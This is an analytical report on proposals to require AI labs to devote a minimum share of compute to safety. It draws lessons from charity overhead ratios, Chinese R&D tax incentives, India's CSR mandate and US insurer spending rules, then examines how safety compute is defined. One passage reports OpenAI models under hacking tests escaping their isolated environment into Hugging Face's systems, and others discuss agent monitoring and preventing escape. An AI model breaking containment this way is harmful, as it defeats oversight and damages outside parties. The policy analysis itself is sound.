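Cutting overhead can also leave a charity unable to show what it achieves. At a network of youth programs to which Gregory and Howard give the pseudonym Learning Goes On Network, program staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand. Many funders want strong evidence of results before they will pay for a system to track results. Funders who judge charities by overhead may therefore deprive them of the means to produce a better measure. A lab under pressure to raise its safety share could do similar damage by neglecting security or record-keeping if the definition of safety excluded them.

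### How far overhead fell

A consultancy's cases can illustrate how the cycle works, but they can't establish how common it is. Lecy and Searing looked for the cycle in about 288,000 tax returns from 1985 to 2007. Average reported overhead fell from 20.9% to 18.3% of spending, a drop they put at $26,000 a year for a nonprofit with $1 million in revenue. Administrative costs fell by more, from 19.1% to 15.3%, while fundraising rose from 1.8% to 3%. The trend was similar in every field they examined.

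Lecy and Searing's sample over-represented large organisations, and its make-up changed over time. To check whether this had produced the trend, they used a second database, which covered all the charities that filed returns, and compared charities of similar size in 1998 and 2003. Reported overhead had fallen among those with revenue above $100,000.

Reported overhead did fall, but 2.6 percentage points in 22 years is a small decline for something called starvation. In Lecy and Searing's year-by-year estimates, which adjust for charities' size and field, overhead reached its lowest point in 2003 and had risen by about 0.4 points by 2007. A self-reinforcing cycle should have kept pushing overhead down, unless charities had little left to cut.

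Lecy and Searing also say they can't separate real cuts in overhead from changes in reporting, and they assume that both contributed. Kim, Charbonneau and Sowa estimate that managers understate overhead by about 10 points, nearly four times the decline, so a modest increase in understatement could explain all of it.

The types of cost that fell are some evidence of a real change in spending. Staff wages and professional fees fell as a share of all spending, executives' pay rose, and benefits and operating costs barely moved. These figures combine the program, management and fundraising columns of Form 990, so moving a bookkeeper's salary from the management column to the program column can't explain the fall in staff wages.

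The figures might reflect other changes, such as charities listing program managers as executives or hiring their own accountants instead of paying outside firms. Because staff wages include the pay of people who run the programs, a fall in wages isn't necessarily a cut in overhead. Lecy and Searing couldn't determine whether charities employed fewer people or paid them less.

Some funders have since become more generous in funding overhead. Ohio State News' *How nonprofits can become more resilient* reports that the Ford Foundation and other big donors now dedicate 20–25% of their grants to overhead or give unrestricted grants.

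### When more overhead went with better results

Even a real cut in overhead harms a charity's mission only if the money was doing something useful. Altamimi and Liu tested this in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle: Does Overhead Spending Really Impact Program Outcomes?* They used data on US arts and cultural nonprofits from 2008 to 2018, and took attendance as the measure of success. As their 2019 conference paper explains, the statistical model includes both the overhead ratio and its square, which allows the relationship to bend. Leaving out the other variables, and writing r for the overhead ratio, the model is:

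attendance = a + b × r − c × r²

If b and c are both positive, attendance rises with overhead until r reaches b ÷ 2c and then falls, in an inverted U. In their summary for The Conversation, Altamimi and Liu put the number of organisations at 22,328 and the peak at 35% overhead. Attendance declined by 9% for organisations that spent far too little on overhead and by 30% for those that spent far too much. In later work, *Relying heavily on contractors can cut attendance by 27%*, the same researchers found that arts nonprofits could lose more than a quarter of their audience by depending on contractors, which is one way of saving on staff.

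A rule that treats movement in one direction as improvement doesn't work when the relationship is an inverted U. Raising overhead from 15% to 25% moves an arts charity towards the peak, but raising it from 45% to 55% moves it away. Two charities on opposite sides of the peak can have the same attendance with very different ratios. According to the conference paper, the rating organisation Charity Navigator recommended a ceiling of 25%. That ceiling would hold arts charities below their estimated best level.

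Raising the ceiling to 35% would not solve the problem, because the peak depends on what the researchers measure. In the conference paper, which used data up to 2016, free attendance peaked at an overhead ratio of 30% and paid attendance at 37%. Altamimi and Liu decline to recommend 35% as a benchmark. Overhead needs also differ by type of charity, since performing arts groups need to advertise and travel and museums need guards, while a homeless shelter doesn't have to sell tickets.

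The direction of cause is also uncertain. Better administration may bring in audiences, but a theatre with growing audiences can also afford better administration. The same rise and fall probably occurs beyond the arts, since an organisation can't achieve anything with no administration or with nothing but administration. Locating the peak requires evidence about the organisations in question. Anyone who proposes a minimum safety share of 25% assumes that labs would still be on the rising side at that level.

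### What the ratio is still good for

Altamimi and Liu's results should also worry critics of the ratio, since spending far too much on overhead went with a bigger loss than spending far too little. Laurie Styron, who runs the rating organisation CharityWatch, gives the fullest defence of the ratio in *Busting the Myths of “The Overhead Myth”* (2021). Styron objects that critics blame the ratio for cuts to spending it doesn't penalise. Computers used in programs and training for program staff count as program spending, so a charity can pay for both without raising its overhead. This weakens some of the claims that the ratio starves charities, including complaints about underpaid youth workers, although spending on finance and fundraising systems still counts as overhead.

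Styron's stronger argument is that most donors have no better measure than the overhead ratio. Even a cursory three-hour check of each charity's claims about its impact would take 30,000 hours for 10,000 charities. Those claims are also easier to manipulate than financial accounts, because a charity that misses its goal can change the goal. Someone deciding whether to give $50 to a caller can't pay for an independent study, as a foundation can.

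For that person, a very high ratio is a useful warning. Styron cites a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission and state agencies accused commercial fundraisers of deceiving donors with more than 1.3 billion calls. The fundraisers kept as much as 90 cents of every dollar donated. She concedes that choosing a charity with 21% overhead over one with 23% doesn't reliably find the better charity. An outsider should be just as wary of ranking a lab with a 6% safety share below one with 8%.

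A warning about high overhead applies to few charities. The economist Dean Karlan analysed the tax returns of almost 55,000 nonprofits with revenue above $1 million. In *Here's how to determine if that charity is worth your dollars* (2014), he found that only 2.5% had overhead above half their spending, and that they received 1% of public contributions. He considers the ratio useful for weeding out potential fraud "but nothing more". Even that use is limited, because his count relies on what the charities reported, and a charity that sets out to cheat its donors has reason to hide its overhead too. The ratio is better at exposing waste that a charity reports honestly.

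## What happens under rules that require a minimum share of spending

Charities are an imperfect guide to AI labs. Donors press charities to keep overhead low, while outsiders would press labs to devote a high share to safety, so a lab might neglect the quality of its safety work as well as any work that didn't count as safety. The motives also differ, because a charity exists to run its programs and would gladly spend more on them, while an AI company makes its money from customers and more capable models.

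Minimum-share rules for companies are a closer comparison. Such a rule requires a company to put at least a set fraction of its spending, income or profit toward a named purpose, often one it would otherwise neglect. Economists have studied an Indian law on corporate social spending, an American law on how health insurers use their premiums, and a Chinese tax cut for firms that spend enough on research. The Chinese scheme is optional, since a firm can forgo the cut and pay the ordinary tax.

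### China's tax cut for research spending

Under China's InnoCom program, firms that spend enough on research and development (R&D) pay less tax on their profits. After a 2008 reform, qualifying firms paid 15% instead of the ordinary 25%. To qualify, large firms (sales above 200 million yuan, or about $30 million) had to spend at least 3% of their sales on R&D, medium-sized firms 4%, and small firms 6%. Chen, Liu and colleagues studied the program in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year.

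A firm could save far more in tax than it spent to reach the threshold. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and a taxable profit of 30 million, and spends 2.9% of its sales on R&D. Raising that share to 3% costs 300,000 yuan, while the lower tax rate saves about 3 million yuan a year.

Many firms spent almost exactly the minimum, a pattern economists call bunching. In 2011 large firms bunched at 3%, medium-sized firms at 4% and small firms at 6%, and no group bunched at another group's minimum. Foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before 2008, and the large ones showed no clear bunching then. After the reform removed their tax advantage, large foreign-owned firms bunched at 3% too.

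Chen and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from the minimum to estimate what the firms near it would have reported without the tax cut. In 2011, reported R&D near the minimum was 25% above this estimate for large firms, 17% for medium-sized firms and 10% for small ones.

Part of the increase was reclassification. Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries and business travel, so a firm can report more R&D by relabeling costs it already has. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly exactly where R&D reached the required level. Among large firms, the drop equaled 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they had to report. Some of this may be legitimate, since a firm could have actually moved money from administration to research, or begun to count research costs it used to overlook.

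In a model fitted to the large firms' returns, reclassified costs made up an estimated 24.2% of the R&D that participating firms reported, and real R&D at the median participating firm rose by 16.4%. Together, these figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of the increase in reported R&D was reclassified costs. If a firm reports 100 yuan of R&D, about 76 yuan is real, and the firm would have spent about 65 without the program, so about 24 of the 35-yuan increase is reclassified. This calculation mixes an average with a median, so the true fraction could be quite different. The real increase was still useful, since doubling real R&D raises a firm's productivity by an estimated 9% in the same model.

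Outside records seem to have prevented cruder forms of cheating. The tax authority keeps the invoices between a firm and its business partners, which makes it hard to invent research purchases or hide sales. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms understated their sales to improve the ratio. Applicants also had to pass a special audit. The model implies that firms could easily overstate their R&D a little, but that the expected cost rose steeply with the size of the overstatement. Reclassification was harder to catch because the firm had spent the money and misdescribed what it was for.

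### India's 2% rule, and how a floor can become a ceiling

India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain thresholds of size or profit to spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), or explain why they didn't. The rule has applied since the fiscal year ending in March 2015. The list of qualifying activities is very broad and includes education, health, environmental work, the arts and technology incubators at universities. The penalty for neither spending nor explaining was 10,000 rupees (about $150), plus 1,000 rupees for each further day.

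*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) has figures from before and after the law for 55 of India's 100 largest companies.

| Spending in 2014 | Companies | Average share of profit, 2014 | Average share of profit, 2015 | Total spending, 2014 | Total spending, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
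| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Companies that had spent less than the minimum raised their spending towards it, and those that had spent more cut theirs. By 2015, a large cluster of companies was spending about 2%. The ten companies in the second row had provided more than half of all the spending before the law, and their cuts offset 40% of the increase from the other 45.

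With so few companies and no control group, the figures might only show unusually high and low spenders returning to normal. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this. The typical company spent about 1% of its profit in 2014, so a return to normal should have reduced spending among companies that started between 1% and 2%. Their spending instead rose by about 0.4 percentage points, which suggests they were moving toward the 2% set in the law.

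*Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) also found that companies with voluntary CSR programs cut them back after the law. A summary by Columbia Business School, where Rajgopal works, reports that companies that had been spending more than 2% cut their spending by 33%, and that total CSR spending fell. Among Dharmapala and Khanna's 55 companies, total spending rose by about 16%. The two studies therefore differ on whether the law increased total spending, but both found that the most generous companies reduced theirs.

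Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that some companies gave less after the law because they had used CSR to stand out, and the requirement made this harder. If good companies spend 4% and bad ones nothing, customers can use the spending to tell them apart. Once the bad companies spend 2%, a good one might need to spend 8% to look as different as before, and it may decide that this costs too much. Other possibilities are that 2% came to look normal, or that the requirement weakened managers' own wish to give. One executive quoted by Columbia Business School complained that boards now asked of a project, "does it count as CSR". The companies Rajgopal and Tantri studied also spent more on advertising after the law. This fits the first explanation best, since companies that found it harder to stand out through CSR had reason to pay for another way to do so.

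### The American rule for health insurers

Since 2011, the US Affordable Care Act has required health insurers to spend at least 80% of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers on medical care, and at least 85% of those from large employers. The rest can go to administration and profit. An insurer that spends too little on care has to refund the difference to its customers, so if it collects $100 and the minimum is 80%, spending $79 means it pays back $1. The rule was meant to lower premiums.

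Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, compared insurers that had been below the minimum with insurers that already met it, using data from 2005 to 2013. In the market for individual policies, the rule raised the share for insurers that had been below the minimum by 7.3 percentage points, close to their original shortfall of about 8 points.

Insurers already above the minimum changed their shares little, so a minimum doesn't always lead those spending more to cut back to it. The average share in the individual market rose from 84.1% in 2011 to 92.9% in 2016, according to figures cited by the economist Zhao, although wider reforms had changed that market in 2014.

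The insurers met the rule mainly by spending more. Their spending on care rose by about 7% on average and by 11% in the third year. Premiums may have dipped at the start but didn't measurably fall after that. An insurer might prefer to spend more on care because that can leave it more money for administration and profit than cutting premiums would. Suppose it collects $100 in premiums and spends $75 on care. To spend 80% of premiums on care, it can cut premiums to $93.75, which leaves $18.75, or let spending on care rise to $80, which leaves $20.

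The rule also weakens insurers' incentive to control costs. An insurer below the minimum that negotiates $1 off a hospital bill has to refund the whole dollar to its customers and still pay its negotiators. Cicala and colleagues found some evidence that the affected insurers cut administrative spending, as one would expect if they negotiated less, but their data on this began only in 2010.

Reclassification played a small part, since the quality-improvement programs that insurers could count as medical spending came to only about 1% of premiums. It is less clear whether the extra money went to higher prices for the same care or to more generous policies. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had very likely reduced what patients paid out of pocket. The rule may therefore have helped patients, though not in the way Congress intended.

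### Why effort leaves what nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a well-known economic model that explains why a rule can raise what it measures and damage something else. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example in the paper is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would draw teachers away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed salary and, up to that point, don't mind how they divide it. A bonus for one task makes an hour spent on it worth more to the worker than an hour spent on a task without a bonus.

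Suppose a lab's safety researcher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She can run experiments, which appear in the compute records, or she can choose which experiments to run and check the results, which don't. Experiments are worthless if no one chooses them carefully or checks the results, so let the value of her week be the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. If her manager asks for 20 hours of each, the value is 20 × 20 = 400. Now the lab adds a bonus for chip-hours used. She works 50 hours and spends them all running experiments, so the value is 50 × 0 = 0. Even if she still spends 5 of those hours on the unmeasured task out of conscience, the value is only 45 × 5 = 225. In both cases, the lab's records would show more safety work than before the bonus.

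Holmstrom and Milgrom's central result is that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as other activities that compete for the same attention become harder to measure. If the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks draw on the same hours, as in this example, the best contract is a fixed salary with no bonus.

In milder cases, where the worker still does some of each task, a bonus can be worth paying. If the employer can measure the first task without error, the formula is:

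best bonus = value of measured task − (value of unmeasured task × displacement)

The best bonus for one more hour of the measured task is the value of that hour minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Displacement is the number of hours the unmeasured task loses when the measured one gains an hour. If an hour of the measured task is worth $100, an hour of the unmeasured task is worth $80, and displacement is half an hour, the best bonus is $100 − $40 = $60. If the unmeasured task is worth $160 an hour and displacement is three-quarters of an hour, the formula gives $100 − $120 = −$20, so the employer should not reward the measured task. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, displacement is negative and the bonus should be more than $100. A minimum safety share could have this effect if access to more chips made researchers more ambitious about what to study.

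Another option in the model is to restrict the activity that competes with the neglected task, rather than reward the neglected task itself. For AI, that would mean limiting the compute a lab may use for capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. The lab would then gain less by withholding compute from safety research, but it would have just as much reason to relabel capability research.

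### Where a minimum share worked

Each of these rules increased some of the activity it targeted. Chinese firms did more real research, most large Indian companies that had been giving less than 2% gave more, and American insurers spent more on care. The rules differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, but comparisons within the United States and within India are useful.

Before the federal law, 29 American states had minimum shares for health insurers. In states that required 75% or more, over 40% of individual coverage in 2010 was with insurers below the state minimum. State officials used forecasts of the share when they approved premiums, and often didn't enforce the minimum against what insurers actually spent. The federal rule applied to actual spending and automatically required insurers to pay refunds proportional to any shortfall. Insurers refunded more than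 $1 billion for 2011 alone. Nationwide, the portion of individual coverage with insurers whose share was below 80% fell from 52% in 2010 to 30% in 2013.

A narrow definition probably helped too. Medical claims are mostly bills from doctors and hospitals, so an insurer can't easily pass off its marketing as care. India's definition was much looser, and companies could also explain why they hadn't spent the money instead of spending it. Of the 53 large companies whose reports Dharmapala and Khanna could use, about a third spent 2% or more. Nearly all the others explained why they hadn't, often saying that the rule was new or that they had struggled to find worthy causes in time.

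*Beyond disclosure* compares the environmental and social ratings of Indian companies with those of similar companies elsewhere, and finds that the Indian ratings improved after the law. Among companies that had spent less than 2%, 87% increased their spending. But ratings improved strongly only at companies whose CSR committee was largely independent of management and included an expert. The improvement was much weaker where the money went to political causes or family trusts. Companies chose their own committees, so those with good ones may already have cared more about CSR.

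### Which lessons apply to AI labs

Labs that already spend more than the minimum would probably cut back, as generous companies in India did. Safety research is largely voluntary, and a lab may do more of it than its rivals partly to attract staff and customers who care about safety. An insurer's share depends more on its costs and competitors, which may be why insurers above the minimum stayed there. The risk of cuts is greatest when the minimum is low. The AI Futures Project would start at around 5% of compute, and Anthropic may already be near that level, since its 6% was a share of research compute alone. Because there are only a handful of leading labs, a cut at one could outweigh increases at the rest. A rule could forbid labs to fall below their own previous shares, but labs that expected such a rule would have reason to keep their shares low until it took effect.

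Labs would also lose interest in making safety research more efficient, just as insurers lost interest in saving money. If a safety team learned to do the same research with half the chips, its lab's safety share would fall. A lab already at the minimum would then have to use the freed chips for other safety work, however little it was worth, or break the rule.

Reclassification could be worse at labs than it was in China. Chinese firms mainly relabeled administrative expenses, which had a median of about 6% of sales, whereas labs could relabel any of their dual-use work. Chen and colleagues also needed thousands of tax returns to detect the pattern, and nobody could detect it in reports from five labs. Research inside a lab also produces no outside invoice showing what the work was for. But if a lab gives compute to outside researchers, they can confirm that they received it. One way to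 adapt the American refund would therefore be to require a lab that missed its minimum to give the missing chip-hours to independent safety researchers.

The Chinese evidence that firms did useful research with the extra money is harder to apply. Those firms kept much of the benefit through higher productivity, so they had a reason to spend the money well. Indian investors seem to have expected almost no return from CSR. When the government first announced compulsory CSR in 2010, the affected companies lost about 3% of their value relative to similar companies just below the profit threshold. Safety research probably falls between the two. Some of it makes products more reliable, and a lab required to spend more would have good reason to start there. The research least likely to pay for itself, such as work on dangers that today's customers never encounter, could remain as neglected as before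 while the safety share rose.

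## What counts as safety compute

How much dual-use work a lab could relabel as safety depends on the definition of safety. Labs use their chips for many jobs that somebody could reasonably call safety work, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, testing them for dangerous skills, monitoring what they do and protecting them from theft. In late summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a percentage that sounds like a safety share, but the two percentages cover different jobs and are shares of different totals.

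### Anthropic's 6%

Alongside its 6% estimate for safety work, Anthropic reported on September 17, 2026 that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the same week, July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes. The two figures may overlap, because AI agents can do safety research too. Anthropic discussed an example of a rule corresponding to each figure. A lab could reserve some compute for safety work, or it could limit how much its AI research agents may use.

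The company also cautioned that the 6% doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training the most advanced models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Suppose a lab has 20 people training large models on 10,000 chips and another 20 studying the behavior of small models on 200 chips. Half of its researchers work on safety, but they use 2% of its research compute.

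The argument that safety research needs little compute is fair, but it is also convenient for a company with a low figure. Researchers choose projects to suit the chips they can get, so safety research may seem to need little compute partly because safety teams have never had much.

Anthropic's figures suggest that an activity's share of compute can be far from its share of the work. The company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, based on a sample of about 15,000 tasks, while AI-driven research used only 12% of the compute in July. Some of the gap may come from comparing different months, since Claude's share of the work was below 1% in February and rising quickly. The two measures may also define AI-led work differently.

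The 6% figure reflects how Anthropic divides its compute while it competes with other labs. The company expects its figures to change if labs agree to slow down together.

### OpenAI's 20%

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. Compared with Anthropic's 6%, this looks like more than three times the commitment.

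But the 20% compares monitoring compute only with the compute used by the work being monitored. If a monitored job takes 100 chip-hours, monitoring takes another 20, or about 17% of the combined total. To calculate monitoring's share of all research compute, we would also need to know how much of the research the system covers.

| Portion of research under monitoring | Monitoring per 100 chip-hours of research | Monitoring as a share of research compute |
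|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 chip-hours | 2% |
| 50% | 10 chip-hours | 9% |
| 100% | 20 chip-hours | 17% |

So a monitoring overhead of 20% is consistent with almost any share of compute up to 17%. Even if the coverage were known exactly, the resulting share would include only monitoring, not research into why models misbehave, whereas Anthropic's figure is for safety work in general. A lab could easily have a monitoring overhead of 20% and a safety share of 6%.

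The word "overhead" adds to the confusion because at a charity it means costs that donors want to shrink, while here it means the compute used for safety. A lower figure could still be good, since OpenAI might find a way to monitor just as well with fewer chips.

### Purpose and effect

Much of the disagreement over what counts as safety compute arises because people usually define safety research by its purpose and capability research by its effect. Dual-use work meets both definitions, so it can count as either.

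A lab that wants a high safety share will classify jobs by their purpose. Dean and Larsen instead classify a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety.

Neither test is easy to apply. A project's purpose depends on what its researchers intend, and a lab can change the description without changing the experiment. A project's effect may not be clear until years later. Dean and Larsen's definitions also overlap. They say capability compute has "any positive capabilities effects" and the research outside it has "minimal" ones, so a project with a small positive effect fits both descriptions. They accept that the line is fuzzy and say its exact position matters little, provided that labs can't use exempt compute for work that greatly improves capability. That is reasonable for a limit on capability research but less reassuring for a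 safety share, since a lab's whole safety budget may be smaller than the amount of compute that fits both descriptions.

### The disputed categories

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the lab adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Counting this training as safety compute makes some sense because it can teach a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and a model without it would be more dangerous to release. But it also turns a text predictor into an assistant that people will pay for, so even a lab with no interest in safety would do it.

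Labs also teach good behavior in the same stage of training as other skills. After a model has learned to predict text, reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless.

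A lab would have to divide the compute used in this stage between safety and other work. If 30% of the practice tasks teach honesty and harmlessness, 70% teach coding, and each coding task takes ten times as much compute as a safety task, then safety accounts for 30% of the tasks but only about 4% of the compute. The lab could also count the entire run as safety training, because the finished model behaves better, or count none of it. Dividing by compute best fits a metric based on compute share, but the lab must still decide how to count tasks that teach a model to be helpful, which is what customers are buying.

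Interpretability research has a better claim to count as safety. Researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model, for example by finding internal patterns that appear when the model is lying. A lab could use this work to catch deception that the model's answers don't reveal, and customers seldom pay for it directly. But engineers who understand a model can often improve it. Under a strict reading of "any positive capabilities effects", a project would no longer count as safety if it gave the training team one useful tip. It seems more sensible to count interpretability as safety until the lab starts using the results to make models more capable, although someone would have to notice when that happened.

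Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a computer network, are among the most direct ways a lab can use compute for safety, because the results can lead it to pause training. On August 7, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model called Astra did so well in internal tests that the company couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. Constantin names this as one of two events that led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

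In the other event, in July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A lab that counted all testing as safety would have recorded the compute behind that breach as safety compute. Hacking tests also measure progress in capability, and a lab that builds realistic tasks for a test can train its next model on similar ones. Dean and Larsen put tests under "internal inference", running models for the company's own use, and split that category by its effect on capability. The same test could therefore fall on either side of that split, depending on what the lab did with the results.

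Misuse classifiers are models that check customers' requests and the answers they receive. They prevent harm directly, and the lab could save money by switching them off, so paying for them is a real sacrifice. But they are closer to an operating expense than to research, and the compute they use grows with the number of customers. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, classifiers take 4% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. In a second version, where the company has moved compute away from capability research, the figures are 11% and 51%. In both versions, classifiers use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does. If classifiers counted as safety, a lab could raise its safety share of total compute just by selling more. Dean and Larsen report them separately, which seems best because readers can then include or exclude them.

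Monitoring of a lab's own AI agents raises a similar problem. The case for counting it is strong after the Hugging Face breach, and it is also a lot of work. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time system, which checks actions before agents carry them out, handled more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. However, a lab needs this monitoring only because it lets AI agents do so much, and that need grows as it hands more over to them.

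Counting the monitoring of AI-driven research as safety compute can raise a lab's safety share when the lab has probably become riskier. Suppose that of every 100 chip-hours of research, a lab uses 6 for safety research and a separate 12 for AI-driven research. Monitoring that adds 20% to the AI-driven part takes another 2.4 chip-hours, and counting it lifts the safety share from 6% to 8.2%. If the lab then doubles its AI-driven research to 24 chip-hours and cuts back on research that people direct, monitoring doubles too, and the safety share rises to 10.3%.

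Security work aims to stop people from stealing models and AI agents from escaping. A thief can remove a stolen model's safeguards, and escaped agents can attack other companies, so security belongs in any broad definition of safety. During its pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and tested them for weaknesses by attacking them. But labs also protect their models because the models are very valuable, as any company guards its trade secrets. Counting security as safety would hardly change a lab's compute share, since most security work needs engineers more than AI chips. It would have a much larger effect on a share of staff or budget, where including the security department could make a lab look far more safety-minded than its rivals.

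Reliability has the weakest claim of the seven to count as safety compute. An agent that deletes the wrong files or invents a medical dose can do real harm, so reducing such errors is safety work in the ordinary sense. But customers also pay for reliability, and a more reliable agent is more capable because it can take on longer tasks with less supervision. If a lab could count all such work, it could meet a minimum safety share through ordinary product improvement. A narrower rule might count only work on rare, severe failures, but the same training often improves everyday accuracy too.

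### Precautions that use no safety compute

Some of the most burdensome precautions wouldn't appear under any of these headings. When OpenAI described its pause in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Delaying a run can set a lab back by months, but it uses no chips. If the lab used the spare chips to serve customers, the safety share of its total compute would not change.

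Other precautions make capability research less efficient. Dean and Larsen give the example of avoiding "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read instead of in words. A lab that insists on readable reasoning may need more compute to reach the same capability, and the extra compute would count as capability research even though the lab used it for the sake of a precaution. A lab that skipped the precaution and put a little of the saved compute into a safety project would report a higher safety share.

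### How relabeling changes the share

In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, capability research takes 64 of every 100 units of compute, misuse classifiers take 4, and other research takes 4. If all the other research is safety research, the safety share of research compute is 5.9%.

Suppose the lab reclassifies 10 of its 64 units of capability research as safety, without changing what any chip runs. Those 10 units might consist of 5 for training from human feedback, 3 for reliability and 2 for tests of hacking skills.

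| What the lab counts as safety | Safety compute | Total it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | 4 | 68 | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers | 8 | 72 | 11.1% |
| Other research and 10 relabeled units | 14 | 68 | 20.6% |
| Other research, classifiers and 10 relabeled units | 18 | 72 | 25.0% |

The total for research doesn't change when a unit moves from one column to the other, so the calculation is:

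safety share of research compute = (safety + relabeled) ÷ (safety + capability)

Each relabeled unit adds about 1.5 percentage points to safety's share of research compute. With the classifiers included, the lab reaches the 25% that the AI Futures Project and ptd both propose. The AI Futures Project would divide by total compute, which gives 18%, but relabeling another 7 units would raise that to 25% too.

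The safety share is sensitive to labeling because capability research is 16 times as large as safety research in this example, so relabeling a sixteenth of capability research as safety doubles the share. A change that small could happen by accident, or through a series of borderline decisions that happen to go the same way. Two honest labs doing identical work could report 6% and 21% because one classifies work by its effect and the other by its purpose.

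Dean and Larsen say that companies can misclassify capability compute without explicit deception. They recommend that companies state outright that they aren't misclassifying it, and that each report describe about 30 projects from outside the capability column, chosen at random and weighted by compute. In the example, about 21 of the 30 projects would be relabeled capability work. A reader who knew the field could at least see what kind of work the lab was calling safety.

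### Defining capability instead

Westover and Sheffield start from capabilities rather than safety. They define the "capabilities activities" that a limit on compute would cover, and exempt certain other work. A substantial cut in the compute used for capabilities activities should substantially slow AI progress.

The exemptions from the limit include narrow safety activities, narrow product development and outside access to the company's models. Westover and Sheffield value outside access because it spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Since the safety exemption covers only narrow work, a safety purpose alone shouldn't be enough to exempt a project.

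In doubtful cases, they prefer false positives to false negatives. A false positive is work that counts as capability research but doesn't speed up AI progress, and a false negative is work that does speed it up but escapes the limit. If nobody can tell whether an interpretability project will improve training, counting it as capability research may prevent some useful safety work. Exempting it could do much more harm, because a company that finds a loophole can use it for a lot of other work, whereas companies have no similar reason to create more false positives.

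This preference would also make a safety share harder to inflate. The share would usually be too low, which wouldn't matter much if it were too low by the same proportion at every lab. But a lab that does most of its safety work by improving how it trains models would look worse than one with a large interpretability team, even if the first lab's work prevented more harm. Labs would also have reason to avoid dual-use safety projects, even though some of these may be the most valuable, because a safer training method protects every user of the model.

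Westover and Sheffield's other simplification works less well for measuring safety compute. They treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, so their definition doesn't need to classify those activities accurately. In Dean and Larsen's example, one misclassified unit is less than 2% of capability research, which a limit on capability could tolerate, but it is a quarter of the safety research.

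They also concede that their definition may be hard to apply, and suggest that removing the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both could make it easier. Without the safety exemption, all safety research would count toward the limit along with capability research, so nobody would have to decide whether each supposed safety project is narrow enough to be exempt.

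The simpler rule could hurt safety research. In Dean and Larsen's second disclosure, where the company has slowed down, 20% of compute goes to capability and 11% to other research. Without either exemption, all 31% would count toward the limit. If the limit stayed at 20%, the company would have to cut research by 11 percentage points, and it would probably cut the work least useful to its business first. If the limit rose to 31%, the company could use the full 31% for capability. A minimum safety share within the limit would prevent that, but somebody would again have to decide which projects counted as safety.

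## What the share is divided by, and OpenAI's 20% pledge

Relabeling work changes the numerator of the safety share, but the denominator can matter even more, especially when a lab promises a percentage and its compute then grows several times over. This happened with OpenAI's 20% pledge, the best-known public pledge of a safety share.

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’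 AI* (2023).

The plan depended on compute because OpenAI wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast numbers of chips to scale up its work.

OpenAI didn't say whether the 20% would be measured in chips, chip-hours or dollars, or how much the effort would get each year. "Secured" could mean only the chips already running, or also those on order. The announcement was clearer about which work would count. OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute", so the compute didn't all have to go to the Superalignment team. But it had to go to aligning superintelligent AI, and OpenAI described its work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models as separate from the new team's.

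### What the team received

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His six sources were familiar with the team's work and spoke anonymously.

OpenAI set each team's compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. According to Kahn's sources, the Superalignment team's budget was far below what OpenAI had promised, and senior managers routinely rejected its flex requests. The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had prevented its more ambitious projects. Leike confirmed part of this under his own name, writing after he resigned in May 2024 that his team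 had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

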